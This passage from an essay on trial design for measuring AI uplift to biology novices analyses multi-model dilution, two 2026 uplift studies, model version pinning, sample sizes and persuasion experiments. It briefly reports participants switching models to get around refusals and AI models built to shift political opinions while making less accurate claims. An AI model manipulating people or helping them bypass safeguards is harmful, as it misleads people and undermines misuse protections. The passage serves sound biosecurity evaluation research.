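and the measured uplift is 5 points, half of what A can do. If there were four equally popular models and only A helped, the measured uplift would be 2.5 points.

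Diluted effects are also much harder to detect. A trial of A alone would need about 140 people per group for 80% power. If the same trial offered both models, its power would fall to about 36%, so a null result would be more likely than not even though A's uplift is twice the margin. Restoring 80% power would take about 430 people per group with two models and nearly 1,500 with four.

The dilution can be milder or worse when participants don't choose between the models at random. Suppose that, of every 100 participants, model A helps 10 succeed who would otherwise fail. The trial will measure the full 10-point effect if all ten choose A, and no effect if they all choose model B.

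Extra models can also directly hurt a participant's performance. Comparing answers takes time, and a confidently worded mistake from model B may lead a novice to abandon correct advice from model A. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about half of the participants with AI access expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. This doesn't show that having several models hurt their performance, since some doubts may have led them to catch mistakes.

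There are also good reasons to expect several models to be better than one. Zhang and colleagues point out that people can check one model's reasoning against another's, and that a misuser might combine models to get around the safeguards of each. People are probably more likely to find the best model when the task gives them quick feedback. Someone who tests code every few minutes will soon notice which model's suggestions work, but someone writing a plan that experts will grade weeks later gets no such feedback. If a study gives people several models and finds no effect on that second kind of task, the result is therefore weaker evidence about any one model.

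When the assumption holds, a multi-model trial can give useful limits on a single model's effect. In the null result above, no single model would add more than 4 points to the internet alone, subject to the usual uncertainty of a confidence interval. In the trial with success rates of 5% and 13%, A's effect would be between 0 and 8 points, provided that people with A do no worse than people with the internet alone. That range is too wide to determine whether A's effect exceeds a 5-point margin.

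### The effect of the whole set

A multi-model trial still identifies the effect of the whole set of models as people use it. VanderWeele and Hernán show that random assignment is enough for this, even if the researchers don't know which version of the treatment each person received. This effect may be the right one to measure for a government that wants to know how much current AI adds to what novices can do, since people who misuse AI outside a trial can also choose among models.

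However, the estimate depends on how people choose between the models. VanderWeele and Hernán caution that when a treatment has different versions, a claim that it is better on average always refers to the way people currently end up with each version. In the dilution example, half the participants used a model that did not help them. If everyone learned that A was better and switched to it, the uplift from the same two models would double from 5 points to 10.

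## Two multi-model studies of 2026 and what they support

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues and the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues both appeared in February 2026, and their results seem at first to conflict. Novices with AI completed the main sequence of tasks in the laboratory trial no more often than novices without it, but in the computer-based study they gave correct answers more than three times as often. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes the two as the most rigorous attempts yet to study AI's biological risks empirically. That description fits the laboratory trial better than the computer-based study, which had far fewer participants and did not assign all of them at random.

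### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Participants attempted five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. They knew the goal of each task but had to work out the method themselves, and they could try as often as they liked. Staff checked each sample against a pass mark. In cell culture, for example, success meant three consecutive samples with at least 70%, 85% and 85% of the cells alive. The virus was harmless and could not reproduce on its own.

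The primary outcome, which the researchers had named in advance, was success at cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Together these three core tasks stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial left out some obstacles a real attempt would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. After the sessions ended, the researchers cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level because they had given participants too little of one material. They did this before learning who had used AI, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either group.

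The treatment group could use every frontier model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. At the start, these included Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 became available on 7 August, for the last 12 sessions, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, for the last five. The researchers chose the three companies based on their models' scores on biology benchmarks. They blocked other companies' models to limit variation in the strength of the treatment, but participants could still choose between stronger and weaker models from the same company.

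### The laboratory results

Four of the 77 people in the treatment group completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the control group (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Two more successes in the treatment group would have raised the ratio to 1.18. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the nonprofit that ran the trial, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could swing a result based on so few completions.

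| Task | Internet-only control | Treatment group | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

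The clearest sign of uplift is in cell culture. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 6% of the time (P = 0.059), just above the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025).

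The second comparison is weaker evidence than its P value suggests. After random assignment, participants chose whether to keep attending, so those who stayed in one group may differ from those who stayed in the other. The researchers also tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance of a false positive, because they considered each task a measure of a separate skill.

The treatment group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, counting people who never succeeded as taking until the end of the trial. Among those who succeeded, the median number of attempts was three in the treatment group and four in the control group.

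Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. The model allows for differences in people's skill and in the difficulty of the tasks. It also assumes that AI's effects on the tasks resemble one another, so the estimate for a task with few successes draws on the others. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated risk ratio is 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (A credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model's assumptions hold. Its upper end matches that of the primary result only by coincidence.)

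Under the same model, the estimated risk ratio for the full core sequence is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, although the raw ratio was below 1. The estimate is higher than the raw ratio because the model also uses data from tasks where the treatment group did better. Active Site treats this interval as its best estimate of the uplift for an average novice. This is a reasonable use of sparse data, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, and it assumes that help with one task is evidence about help with another.

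Participants with AI also tended to get further through the tasks. The researchers divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps, and at every step except the last one in molecular cloning, a larger share of the treatment group than of the control group got that far. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries forward. Some of the first steps also recorded only that participants said they had started.

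A better analysis, which uses the furthest step each person reached, gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. That is moderate evidence of some benefit, but it does not show that those people would have finished given more time.

### Too few successes to detect a doubling

Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the treatment group to complete the core sequence. About 75 people per group would have given 90% power to detect a gap that large. Experts and experienced forecasters surveyed for a companion study expected lower rates, 12% and 27%, but these were still well above the actual rate in either group.

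The researchers recalculated the trial's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, using the control group's actual success rate of 6.6%. They expressed effects as odds ratios, which divide one group's odds of success (successes divided by failures) by the other's. The trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which would raise the success rate to about 12%, and about 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, which would raise it to about 17%.

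The trial gives better evidence against very large effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Both intervals for the core sequence end well below fivefold, although they apply to the whole set of mid-2025 models and not to any later system.

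### Named models in the laboratory trial

OpenAI's models produced 41.7% of the model-generated text, Gemini 2.5 produced 32.6% and Claude produced 25.7%, according to the appendix of Hong and colleagues' paper. The appendix does not report success rates by model. Even if it did, those rates would reflect who chose each model as well as how much the model helped.

In this trial, people who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture. The odds of success rose by a factor of 1.91 for each standard deviation increase in score.

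Total use is no better a guide. Participants' use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. Its link with success at cell culture was unclear, with an odds ratio of 1.39 for each standard deviation of extra use per session and an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. That interval is too wide to rule out a useful benefit from more use, and the estimate combines all the models.

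Participants' opinions of the models have a similar weakness. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and in the treatment group it ranked above every individual model. But people who valued AI could split their votes among several models, so the ranking doesn't show that participants found YouTube more helpful than AI as a whole.

The data do support some statements about specific models. Gemini 2.5 produced about a third of the AI text in the trial. The treatment group had o3 throughout and did not complete the core tasks significantly more often than the control group. GPT-5 could not have contributed to many of the cell-culture successes, because it became available six weeks after the trial began and the median time to success in the treatment group was about 31 days.

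These results don't show that o3 gives novices no uplift. People used Claude less than Gemini, but that doesn't show it was less useful. The results also don't show that GPT-5 made no difference to the later tasks, because everyone in the treatment group received it at the same time, when they already had weeks of practice.

If having the other models as well did not make people do worse, o3 alone probably raised core-task completion by no more than about 7 percentage points. That is the upper end of the trial's 95% interval for the difference in completion, which runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points. The 7-point limit would not apply to Opus 4.1, which participants had for only five sessions.

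### Eight sets of tasks at the computer

Zhang and colleagues recruited two groups of biology novices. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities or social sciences, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program in Python, worked on coding and design problems, usually one problem per person. The tasks came from eight benchmarks. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half per question to 13 hours for the longest problem. On several tests, participants had to select every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones, so guessing rarely worked.

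Participants in the treatment condition could use o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models, with their usual safeguards. They could also use Gemini Deep Research up to once an hour to search the web and write reports. Claude Opus 4 became available about halfway through.

The 47 programmers received their condition and task at random. The other ten alternated between tasks with AI and tasks without it. This compares each person with themselves, which matters in such a small group, but it also makes the next condition predictable. These ten picked their tasks from a shared spreadsheet, under a rule that steered them towards the least-completed benchmark. Someone who knew that the next task would be without AI could still have picked an easier-looking question. What people learned with AI could also have helped them later without it, which would make the measured uplift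 too small.

The study is smaller than its number of answers may suggest. The six written tests contained 206 questions, most answered by two people, so the ten novices produced nearly 400 answers. But 400 answers from ten people reveal much less about novices in general than 400 answers from 400 people would. The coding and design problems had about 15 participants each, with seven or eight per condition.

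### Large gains and unused help

Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than the control group (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio; accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.4. The effect is still large, and even the lower end of the interval is well above 1.

Novices with AI did better than the control condition on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks people to troubleshoot laboratory problems, they averaged 0.28, compared with 0.05 for the control condition and 0.22 for experts without AI. They also beat the experts on two of the other three benchmarks that had expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices could take up to 90 minutes on the same tests, so the comparison does not show that AI gives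 novices an expert's ability.

The exception was Long-Form Virology, a multi-part design problem on which the control group scored 0.58 and the treatment group 0.53, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that giving both groups the key scientific paper removed much of the advantage AI would otherwise have provided. The instructions also omitted a required section, so graders had to drop three of the ten scoring criteria for the last part.

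On most of the tests, the best model working alone did even better than novices with AI. On a test of molecular biology, for example, models alone scored 0.49 and novices with AI scored 0.25. Novices with AI did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, scoring 0.28 compared with 0.21 for the best model alone. That result is less reliable because it covers only 18 questions. A few participants also found some of the exam's questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting answers early.

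### Named models in the computer-based study

One participant's notes on a virology question show how hard it is to credit a single model with a result. Claude and Gemini gave contradictory answers, so the participant turned to outside sources. If the participant then answered correctly, the success depended on having both models, because their disagreement prompted the search. A record of the messages sent to each model would not show this. The study's record is also incomplete because its platform did not log requests to Deep Research, which participants used in 37.5% of the tasks with AI.

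Multi-model access also makes it hard to tell how well each model's safeguards worked. When Zhang and colleagues gave Long-Form Virology directly to four models, two refused most or all of the requests. A novice who met a refusal during the study could have asked another model. The finding that most participants had little difficulty with safeguards therefore applies to the set of models, and one permissive model might have been enough to produce it.

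The scores of models working alone can be attributed to individual models, and they support a limited inference about uplift. On most of the tests, a novice who copied the best model's answers would have beaten the control group. This inference assumes the model would give the novice the same answers it gave the researchers, and it does not show how novices with only that model would behave.

| Statement | Do the data support it? |
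|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 33.5% of the recorded messages. | Yes, although the record leaves out Deep Research. |
| One strong model could raise a novice's score on most of the tests. | Yes, if the novice copied its answers and they matched those it gave when tested alone. |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro makes novices more than three times as accurate. | No. Nobody had Gemini as their only model. |
| Claude Opus 4 added nothing. | No. Only 11% of participants used it, too few to show anything but a very large effect. |
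| The safeguards on o3 do not hinder novices. | No. People who had trouble with o3 could switch to another model. |

The researchers report that adding Opus 4 had no significant impact on their results. This supports treating the study as a single whole despite the change in models, but it is not evidence that Opus 4 provides no uplift.

### The case for offering several models

Most earlier uplift studies tested one model at a time. Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave participants access to several because, in their view, single-model tests leave out much of what a determined person would do, such as cross-checking answers, combining models' strengths, or getting around the models' safeguards.

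This is a good argument for measuring the effect of the whole set, because single-model trials could miss a danger that arises only when people combine models. Participants did some of the checking that the argument describes. About 83% of those with AI tried to verify what the models told them, and the note about Claude and Gemini shows that a disagreement between models could prompt a search for better evidence.

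Neither study shows that having several models helped, because neither had a group with only one. The argument that using several models is more realistic is plausible, but both studies assumed it in their designs and did not test it. The laboratory trial could not have tested the part of this argument about safeguards, because its models had no safety classifiers to get around.

Multi-model access also makes only one aspect of a study realistic. Ordinary customers cannot have a company's classifiers switched off, as the laboratory researchers did, and a real novice could ask people online for help, which the trial prohibited. In the computer-based study, one tool gave participants easy access to many models, which probably encouraged more comparison than separate accounts would have. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, a summary by the Centre for the Governance of AI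 (GovAI) of the views of one of the laboratory trial's authors, cautions that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects.

### Why the results differ

The studies' results differ partly because their control groups had different success rates. In the laboratory study, 55% of the control group succeeded at cell culture, so the risk ratio could not have exceeded 1.81 even if everyone with AI had succeeded. In the computer-based study, the control condition's accuracy was only about 5%, which left room for a much larger ratio. Odds ratios have no such ceiling, but the odds ratio for cell culture was still smaller, at about 1.8 compared with 4.16 in the computer-based study.

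The kind of work probably explains more of the difference. A correct answer on a written test counts as soon as someone submits it, but a novice in a laboratory still has to carry out correct advice properly. The laboratory's primary outcome also required success at all three difficult tasks, while people taking the written tests could miss one question and still get credit for others.

The models' own abilities also mattered. Hong and colleagues found that participants could get usable step-by-step help with cell culture, and the treatment group did better on that task. The group did not do better on molecular cloning, which the models often gave wrong answers about. By contrast, the written tests consisted largely of questions that models could answer well on their own. If AI helps most where its answers are reliable, the choice of tasks alone could produce a large difference between two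 studies.

The longer time allowed in the laboratory may have reduced AI's measured benefit, contrary to what one would expect. Laboratory participants had 156 hours, far more than anyone had for a single problem at the computer. More time gives people longer to benefit from AI, but it also lets the control group catch up. In cell culture, the treatment group reached a 50% success rate in about 31 days and the control group in about 45, so a trial that stopped after a month would have shown a different gap from one that ran for eight weeks.

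The participants differed too. Some participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues had experience in testing language models or writing prompts, which may have helped them get more from the AI. Most participants in the laboratory study were undergraduates, and the preparation they had in common was a four-hour course.

The contrast between hands-on and written work is also less clear than the headlines suggest. The computer-based study found no uplift on Long-Form Virology, the task closest in subject to the laboratory trial's core sequence. The laboratory trial found its clearest signs of uplift in cell culture, which depends heavily on manual skill.

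Differences between the models may also have contributed, but they are unlikely to be the main explanation. Both studies offered o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The laboratory group also had the newer GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, and worked without safety classifiers. Based on these differences alone, one would expect the laboratory trial to show the larger effect.

Gemini 2.5 models accounted for about a third of the recorded AI use in both studies, measured by amount of text in one and number of messages in the other. One study found a large gain and the other a null result, but neither outcome can be attributed to Gemini. To test whether a particular model contributed to the difference, researchers would have to vary access to that model while keeping the tasks, participants and scoring the same.

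## Trial designs that isolate one model

Researchers who vary access to one model have to make sure that the model doesn't change during the trial. Companies often change a product without changing its name, and the changes can be large. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had UK adults discuss politics with language models instructed to change their minds. Two of the models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers believed that the two were the same size and differed only in post-training, the later training that shapes a model's behavior. In a direct comparison, the newer version moved opinions 3.50 points further on a 100-point scale, a big gain given that the older version's entire effect was only about 8.6 points. The newer version's factual claims were also less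 accurate.

If a trial of "GPT-4o" had started with one version and finished with the other, its result would not have described either of them.

### Pinning the model

A pinned model has the same version, settings, tools and safeguards for every participant throughout a study. The interface matters too, because people may get more from a model that is easier to use.

| What to fix | What can go wrong | How to check |
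|---|---|---|
| Version | The company replaces the model behind a familiar name | Ask for a dated snapshot and log the version label that comes with each answer; for downloaded weights, compare file checksums |
| System prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) | Someone edits it | Save a copy with every conversation |
| Tools, such as web search or running code | A new tool appears or an old one stops working | List the permitted tools and log each use |
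| Reasoning budget (how much computation the model may use before it answers) | A new default shortens or lengthens it | Set it explicitly and log how much the model uses |
| Safeguards | The company adjusts a filter without touching the model | Repeat a fixed set of harmless test questions and count refusals |
| Interface | A redesign adds or hides features | Run the model inside the study's own chat window |

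A classifier can change while the version label stays the same, but repeating the same test questions can catch this. A model's wording varies between attempts even when nothing has changed, so researchers should compare rates of refusal and of correct answers. With about 260 questions in each batch, they would have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 10% to 20%.

Web search cannot stay completely fixed because the web changes, but this is less of a problem when the treatment and control groups search it on the same days.

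Kelly and colleagues recommend giving the control group the same interface with the AI features switched off, so that the effect of a better layout isn't mistaken for an effect of the model. If a trial instead compares two models in the same plain window, without telling participants which one they have, the two groups should also have similar expectations, which a comparison with the internet alone can't achieve.

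Pinning a model version usually requires the developer's cooperation. Many of the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed lacked clear information about versions. The expert who noticed rising refusals before his study began had also lost access to the earlier snapshot. He warned that researchers end up comparing "apples and oranges" if a model changes unnoticed during a three-month study.

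Paskov and colleagues propose that providers guarantee access to a fixed version of a model for the length of a study and label every version and configuration. If a version is too sensitive to publish, researchers could use it in a secure environment. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked for an AI company, so the proposal mostly reflects the needs of people who use fixed versions. It includes little about what it would cost companies to keep old models running.

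Kelly and colleagues also recommend pinning, and they list "model version drift" among the threats to a trial's validity, but none of their 33 guidelines deals with versions alone. Under one guideline, researchers should check whether changes to the AI system during the study affected the results. Under the reporting levels, they should state the model, version, settings and prompts. A research team could follow every guideline without arranging a snapshot.

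### When the model changes anyway

If model A raises success from 5% to 12%, and a stricter filter then cuts the rate to 6%, the model's effect falls from 7 percentage points to 1.

If all participants start on the same day and all of A's users get the new filter at once, the trial measures the effect of a changing system, as it does when a new model comes out mid-study. The result will probably be between 1 and 7 points, depending on when participants did the work that mattered.

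If the filter reaches only some participants, the treatment group contains two treatments. The group's average still rests on random assignment, but it mixes the two versions in proportions nobody planned. Researchers can safely compare the versions only if the update was assigned at random. If it was, and the logs show which accounts received it, the comparison is a small experiment on the filter. If people with the newest app got the update first, they may also have been better with computers, which could explain some of the difference in results.

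In a trial that compares model A with model B, an update to A partway through can change what the trial measures, even if every A user gets the update. The trial compares B with the old version of A before the update and with the new version afterward.

Many trials enrol people gradually. If researchers divide each week's recruits equally among the groups, they can split the data at the date the model was updated and report two smaller trials, one for each version. People who were partway through on that date need a separate analysis. The split fails if most of the treatment group started in spring and most of the control group in autumn.

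### One model against the internet

The simplest single-model trial gives one group the internet and another the internet plus model B. It estimates B's effect against the internet alone.

The number of people needed depends on the two success rates, p₁ and p₂. For each group,

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 1.28 to 90% power. Imagine a new model, C, that raises success from 5% to 15%. Then

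n = 3.24² × (0.1275 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 184.

The trial needs about 368 people in all, more than twice as many as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Kelly and colleagues recommend a 0.5% significance level for new claims about AI's effects, which would raise the requirement to about 293 people per group. A stricter level makes a study less likely to report uplift that does not exist. With a fixed number of participants, though, it also makes the study more likely to miss real uplift, which is often the worse mistake in research on misuse.

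The design assumes that the only language model in the treatment group is the one under test, and that the control group has none. Leakage of C into the control group hides part of its effect. If 20% of the control group secretly use C as effectively as the treatment group does, the control group's success rate becomes

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%.

The measured effect falls from 10 points to 8, and power falls from 90% to about 70%. Restoring power to 90% would take about 316 people per group.

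Leakage into the treatment group can have the opposite effect. Suppose model B is useless and 20% of the people assigned to it use C at home. Their group also reaches 7%, so B appears to add 2 points. AI summaries in search results cause the same problem. A trial of several models needs to block these summaries only for the control group, but a single-model trial must block them for everyone. It must also prevent B's browsing tool from reaching another chatbot.

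Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that researchers can defend against rule-breaking by lending participants restricted laptops, blocking sites on the network, recruiting people who are unlikely to meet, or scheduling the groups at different times. Researchers can also let participants admit after the study, without penalty, that they broke the rules. Several experts stressed rewarding people for following the rules instead of relying on detection alone.

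Some experts also suggested removing rule-breakers from the data, but this can bias the result. They may be the most determined or most desperate participants, and removing them from one group makes the groups less alike. Kelly and colleagues recommend keeping everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis. A second analysis can estimate the effect on people who followed their assignment. They also recommend defining compliance in advance, for example as using the assigned tool on more than 80% of tasks, and tracking it with activity logs or screen recordings.

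### Several groups with one model each

A trial can test several models by giving each one its own group and comparing every group with the same internet-only control. Testing three models in separate trials the size of C's would take six groups, or 1,104 people, while a combined trial would take four groups, or 736 people. The combined trial also allows a direct comparison between models, which is the one to use when a new model replaces an old one.

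That second comparison needs many more participants. Suppose C is due to replace B, and people succeed 12% of the time with B and 15% with C. Distinguishing B from C takes about 2,720 people per group by the same formula, nearly 15 times as many as distinguishing C from the internet. Most of the increase arises because the formula divides by the square of the difference, so a gap of 3 points instead of 10 multiplies the requirement by about 11.

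A trial designed only for comparisons with the internet can therefore mislead people who use it to rank the models. With 184 people per group, the trial has 90% power to detect C's effect and about 68% power to detect B's, but only about 13% power to detect a difference between the two models. A significant result for C and a null result for B would be unsurprising, and a reader might conclude from them that B is the safer model. Showing that one model gives more uplift than another requires testing that difference directly.

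Leakage between the groups makes the comparison even harder. If 20% of each group use the other group's model, the success rates become 14.4% and 12.6%. The gap shrinks from 3 percentage points to 1.8, and detecting it takes about 7,570 people per group. If people in both groups used a strong outside model, that would also tend to make B and C look alike.

### The persuasion experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues used this design with very large samples, testing 19 models in three studies with 76,977 participants. Many people took part in more than one study and were counted each time. According to account records, there were 42,357 different people.

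In the first study, a program gave each participant a 75% chance of a persuasive conversation with a model, a 20% chance of joining the control group and a 5% chance of reading a fixed message. It then chose a size category and a model within that category. The largest group, 6,900 people, talked with GPT-4o, while only 734 talked with one small model. All the models shared a control group of 6,098 people. Most of them also chatted with an AI, but about something other than politics, so the experience of chatting could explain little of the change in opinions.

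The third study compared four leading models, with about 5,500 people assigned to each of three of them and 2,060 to the fourth, xAI's Grok-3. About half the conversations used an extra program that picked the most persuasive reply. Without it, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.76 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.51 and Grok-3 by 9.05. Even the gap of 1.25 points between the first two was statistically significant (P = 0.004). (The older GPT-4o's reported effect was 8.62 points. Subtracting that from 11.76 gives 3.14, not the 3.50 found in the direct comparison, so the two calculations must have used different data or adjustments.)

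Samples of this size were practical partly because the conversations took place online and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers also measured opinions on a 100-point scale before and after each conversation. A change on that scale carries more information than a pass or fail result, so each participant contributed more to the estimate than a novice in a laboratory would.

Dropout still differed between models. In the first study, 10.6% of the people assigned to the smallest model never gave a final opinion, compared with 3.1% in both the GPT-4o group and the control group. The researchers reran their analyses with each missing final opinion replaced by the person's original one, and the main results held. In an uplift trial lasting weeks, far more people could quit if the model is frustrating, and those who stay might be unusually persistent. If the outcome is completing a task,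 researchers can count everyone who drops out as not having completed it.

These results concern persuasion by AI, with participants as the models' targets rather than people the models were helping. The researchers wrote the models' instructions, so participants' skill at getting good work out of a chatbot mattered little. In an uplift trial, that skill is part of what researchers measure. The experiments show that random assignment can separate models under the right conditions, but their scores don't show which model would help a novice most.

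### A factorial trial

In a factorial trial of two models, A and B, one group gets the internet alone, one gets A, one gets B, and one gets both. The trial can estimate all four target comparisons, including what B adds for people who already have A.

In the running example, the trial would measure the two 12% success rates that a multi-model trial leaves unknown. The equation a + b + c = 8 could then be solved as 7 + 7 − 6, where the −6 reflects the overlap between the models.

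Researchers often summarise a factorial trial by each model's average effect, because this average uses data from every participant. B's average effect is 4 points, which equals its Shapley value and has the same weakness. A report should therefore also give B's separate effects, 7 points without A and 1 point with A.

The average is a good summary only when one factor makes little difference to the effect of the other. This was the case in Hackenburg and colleagues' second study, which crossed two training methods instead of two models. One method trained a model on conversations that had already changed people's minds. The other used a second program to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. The researchers assigned nearly 20,000 people to the four combinations, using a small and a large version of Meta's Llama. Choosing between replies increased persuasion by 2.32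 points. Training on past conversations increased it by 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers found no significant evidence that either method changed the effect of the other.

Testing for such a change, called an interaction, needs a large trial. Kelly and colleagues say it takes about four times as many people as testing for an average effect, because the difference between B's two effects has twice the standard error of their average, and halving a standard error takes four times the sample. An interaction smaller than the average effect needs an even larger trial. The interaction in the running example is unusually large, at −6 points, but detecting it with 90% power would still take about 1,090 people in each of the four groups.

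The number of groups also grows quickly, reaching eight with three models. Leakage can damage several comparisons at once, because a person assigned to A who secretly uses B has in effect moved to the group with both. If many people do this, the success rate measured for A alone moves closer to the rate for both models, and B appears to add less than it does.

### Adding or removing one model

To estimate what a release will change, researchers need only two of those groups. Everyone has the same existing models, and a random half also get the new one. A regulator considering whether to withdraw a model can run the reverse trial, in which a random half of participants lose access to that model and everyone keeps the other existing models.

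When A and B are the only models, a trial of adding B and a trial of removing it both compare A with A plus B. In practice, the results can differ because a trial of adding B uses the models available when B came out, while a trial of removing it also includes everything released since. Removing B in a trial may also differ from withdrawing it from public use, because the public keeps the skills and saved answers it has already gained from B, while participants who never had B have gained none.

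These designs measure the effect of making a model available, whether or not people choose to use it. If participants ignore B, the measured effect will be close to zero even if B would have helped them. That result correctly estimates the effect of releasing or withdrawing B under current habits, but habits can change. Researchers also have to keep every model in the set at a fixed version. An update to A that reaches both groups at once leaves the comparison fair but changes the baseline to which B is added.

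The biggest obstacle is sample size. Detecting a rise from 12% to 13% with 90% power takes about 23,000 people per group. That total of about 46,000 is more than the number of different people who took part in the three persuasion experiments combined.

A company may be able to reach that many participants when it releases a product in stages. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that staged releases could offer a cheap way to compare people with and without access, because companies often can't give a new product to everybody at once. If server capacity or geography determines who gets the model first, the two groups may be similar enough to compare. Random selection would be safer, since regions differ in many ways. Researchers would still need to give both groups a suitable test, because customers don't ordinarily do tasks that stand in for making a weapon.

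### Crossover trials

In a crossover trial, each person works under two conditions in random order. Each person's results are compared with their own, so differences in ability matter less. Suppose people do one task with only the internet and a similar task with model C. If success on the two tasks has a correlation of 0.3, about 135 people are enough to distinguish a 15% success rate with C from 5% with only the internet, compared with 368 in two separate groups. Distinguishing C from B, at 15% and 12%, would take about 1,910 people instead of about 5,440.

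The same two conditions can estimate either a model's effect against the internet or the effect of replacing one model with another. The gain in efficiency depends on the first condition not affecting results in the second. Medical researchers can wait for a drug to leave the body, but waiting doesn't reliably make people forget what a chatbot taught them.

Suppose half the participants use model A first and half use it second. People succeed 12% of the time with A. Without it, they succeed 5% of the time if they have never used it and 9% of the time if they have already practised with it.

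| | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 12% with A | 9% without A |
| Internet alone first | 5% without A | 12% with A |

The average is 12% with A and 7% without it, so A appears to add 5 points instead of 7. Looking only at the first task gives the correct 7, but this makes the study an ordinary two-group trial and loses the saving. When the study compares two models, the lasting effect acts as leakage, because someone who switches from A to B keeps what they learned from A.

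Crossover trials work best with many short, separate questions of similar difficulty. They are poorly suited to laboratory work, because a person who learns to grow cells in the first month cannot start again as a novice in the second. Researchers should also randomize the order of conditions and keep participants from choosing their tasks after learning which condition comes next. The alternating design that Zhang and colleagues used for their written tests did not fully meet either requirement.

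### A trial that keeps going

All these designs test models that may soon be out of date. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that reviewers ask why a study didn't test some other model, even though testing it would mean recruiting a new group of people. METR suggests that where decision-makers need constant evidence, a "continuous" trial could recruit new participants as new models come out.

In such a trial, each new model could have its own group, and new participants would keep joining the internet-only control group because conditions change. Suppose the control group's success rate rises from 5% in the first year to 8% in the second, as online guides improve or more experienced people sign up. If 15% of participants using a model succeed in the second year, the model adds 7 points over that year's controls but would appear to add 10 over the first year's. Each model's main comparison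 should therefore be with control participants assigned during the same period.

In a continuous trial, comparing this year's model with last year's requires some new participants to use the old model. That is possible only if the company still provides the old snapshot, so this design depends more than any other on guaranteed access to specific versions. Leakage also gets worse over time, as more everyday software includes AI and former participants talk about the tasks.

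METR mainly proposes a less ambitious series of thorough trials, perhaps twice a year at first, whose results would help check the benchmarks used for each release in between. METR reports that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and needed the full attention of four people for more than a year. Most of the costs were fixed, and METR notes that giving participants another model is straightforward once they are in place. That saving applies when everyone shares a set of models, but sharing hides the added model's effect. A new single-model group costs more because it needs new people, each with laboratory time and materials.

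METR limits its proposal to releases that a company can partly reverse. If a trial finds that a model hosted on a company's own servers needs stronger safeguards, the company can still tighten them, and a few months of extra risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. A company that has published a model's weights cannot tighten safeguards this way, so a single-model trial of an open model is most useful before release.

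## What single-model trials have found

A trial of the imaginary model C needed 184 people in each group. Real single-model trials on misuse have been much smaller. OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4 had 100 participants in total, and one of Anthropic's 2026 trials had ten, seven of whom used the model. Most of these trials are about biology, and most ask people to write a plan or protocol, which experts grade.

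### The trials of 2024

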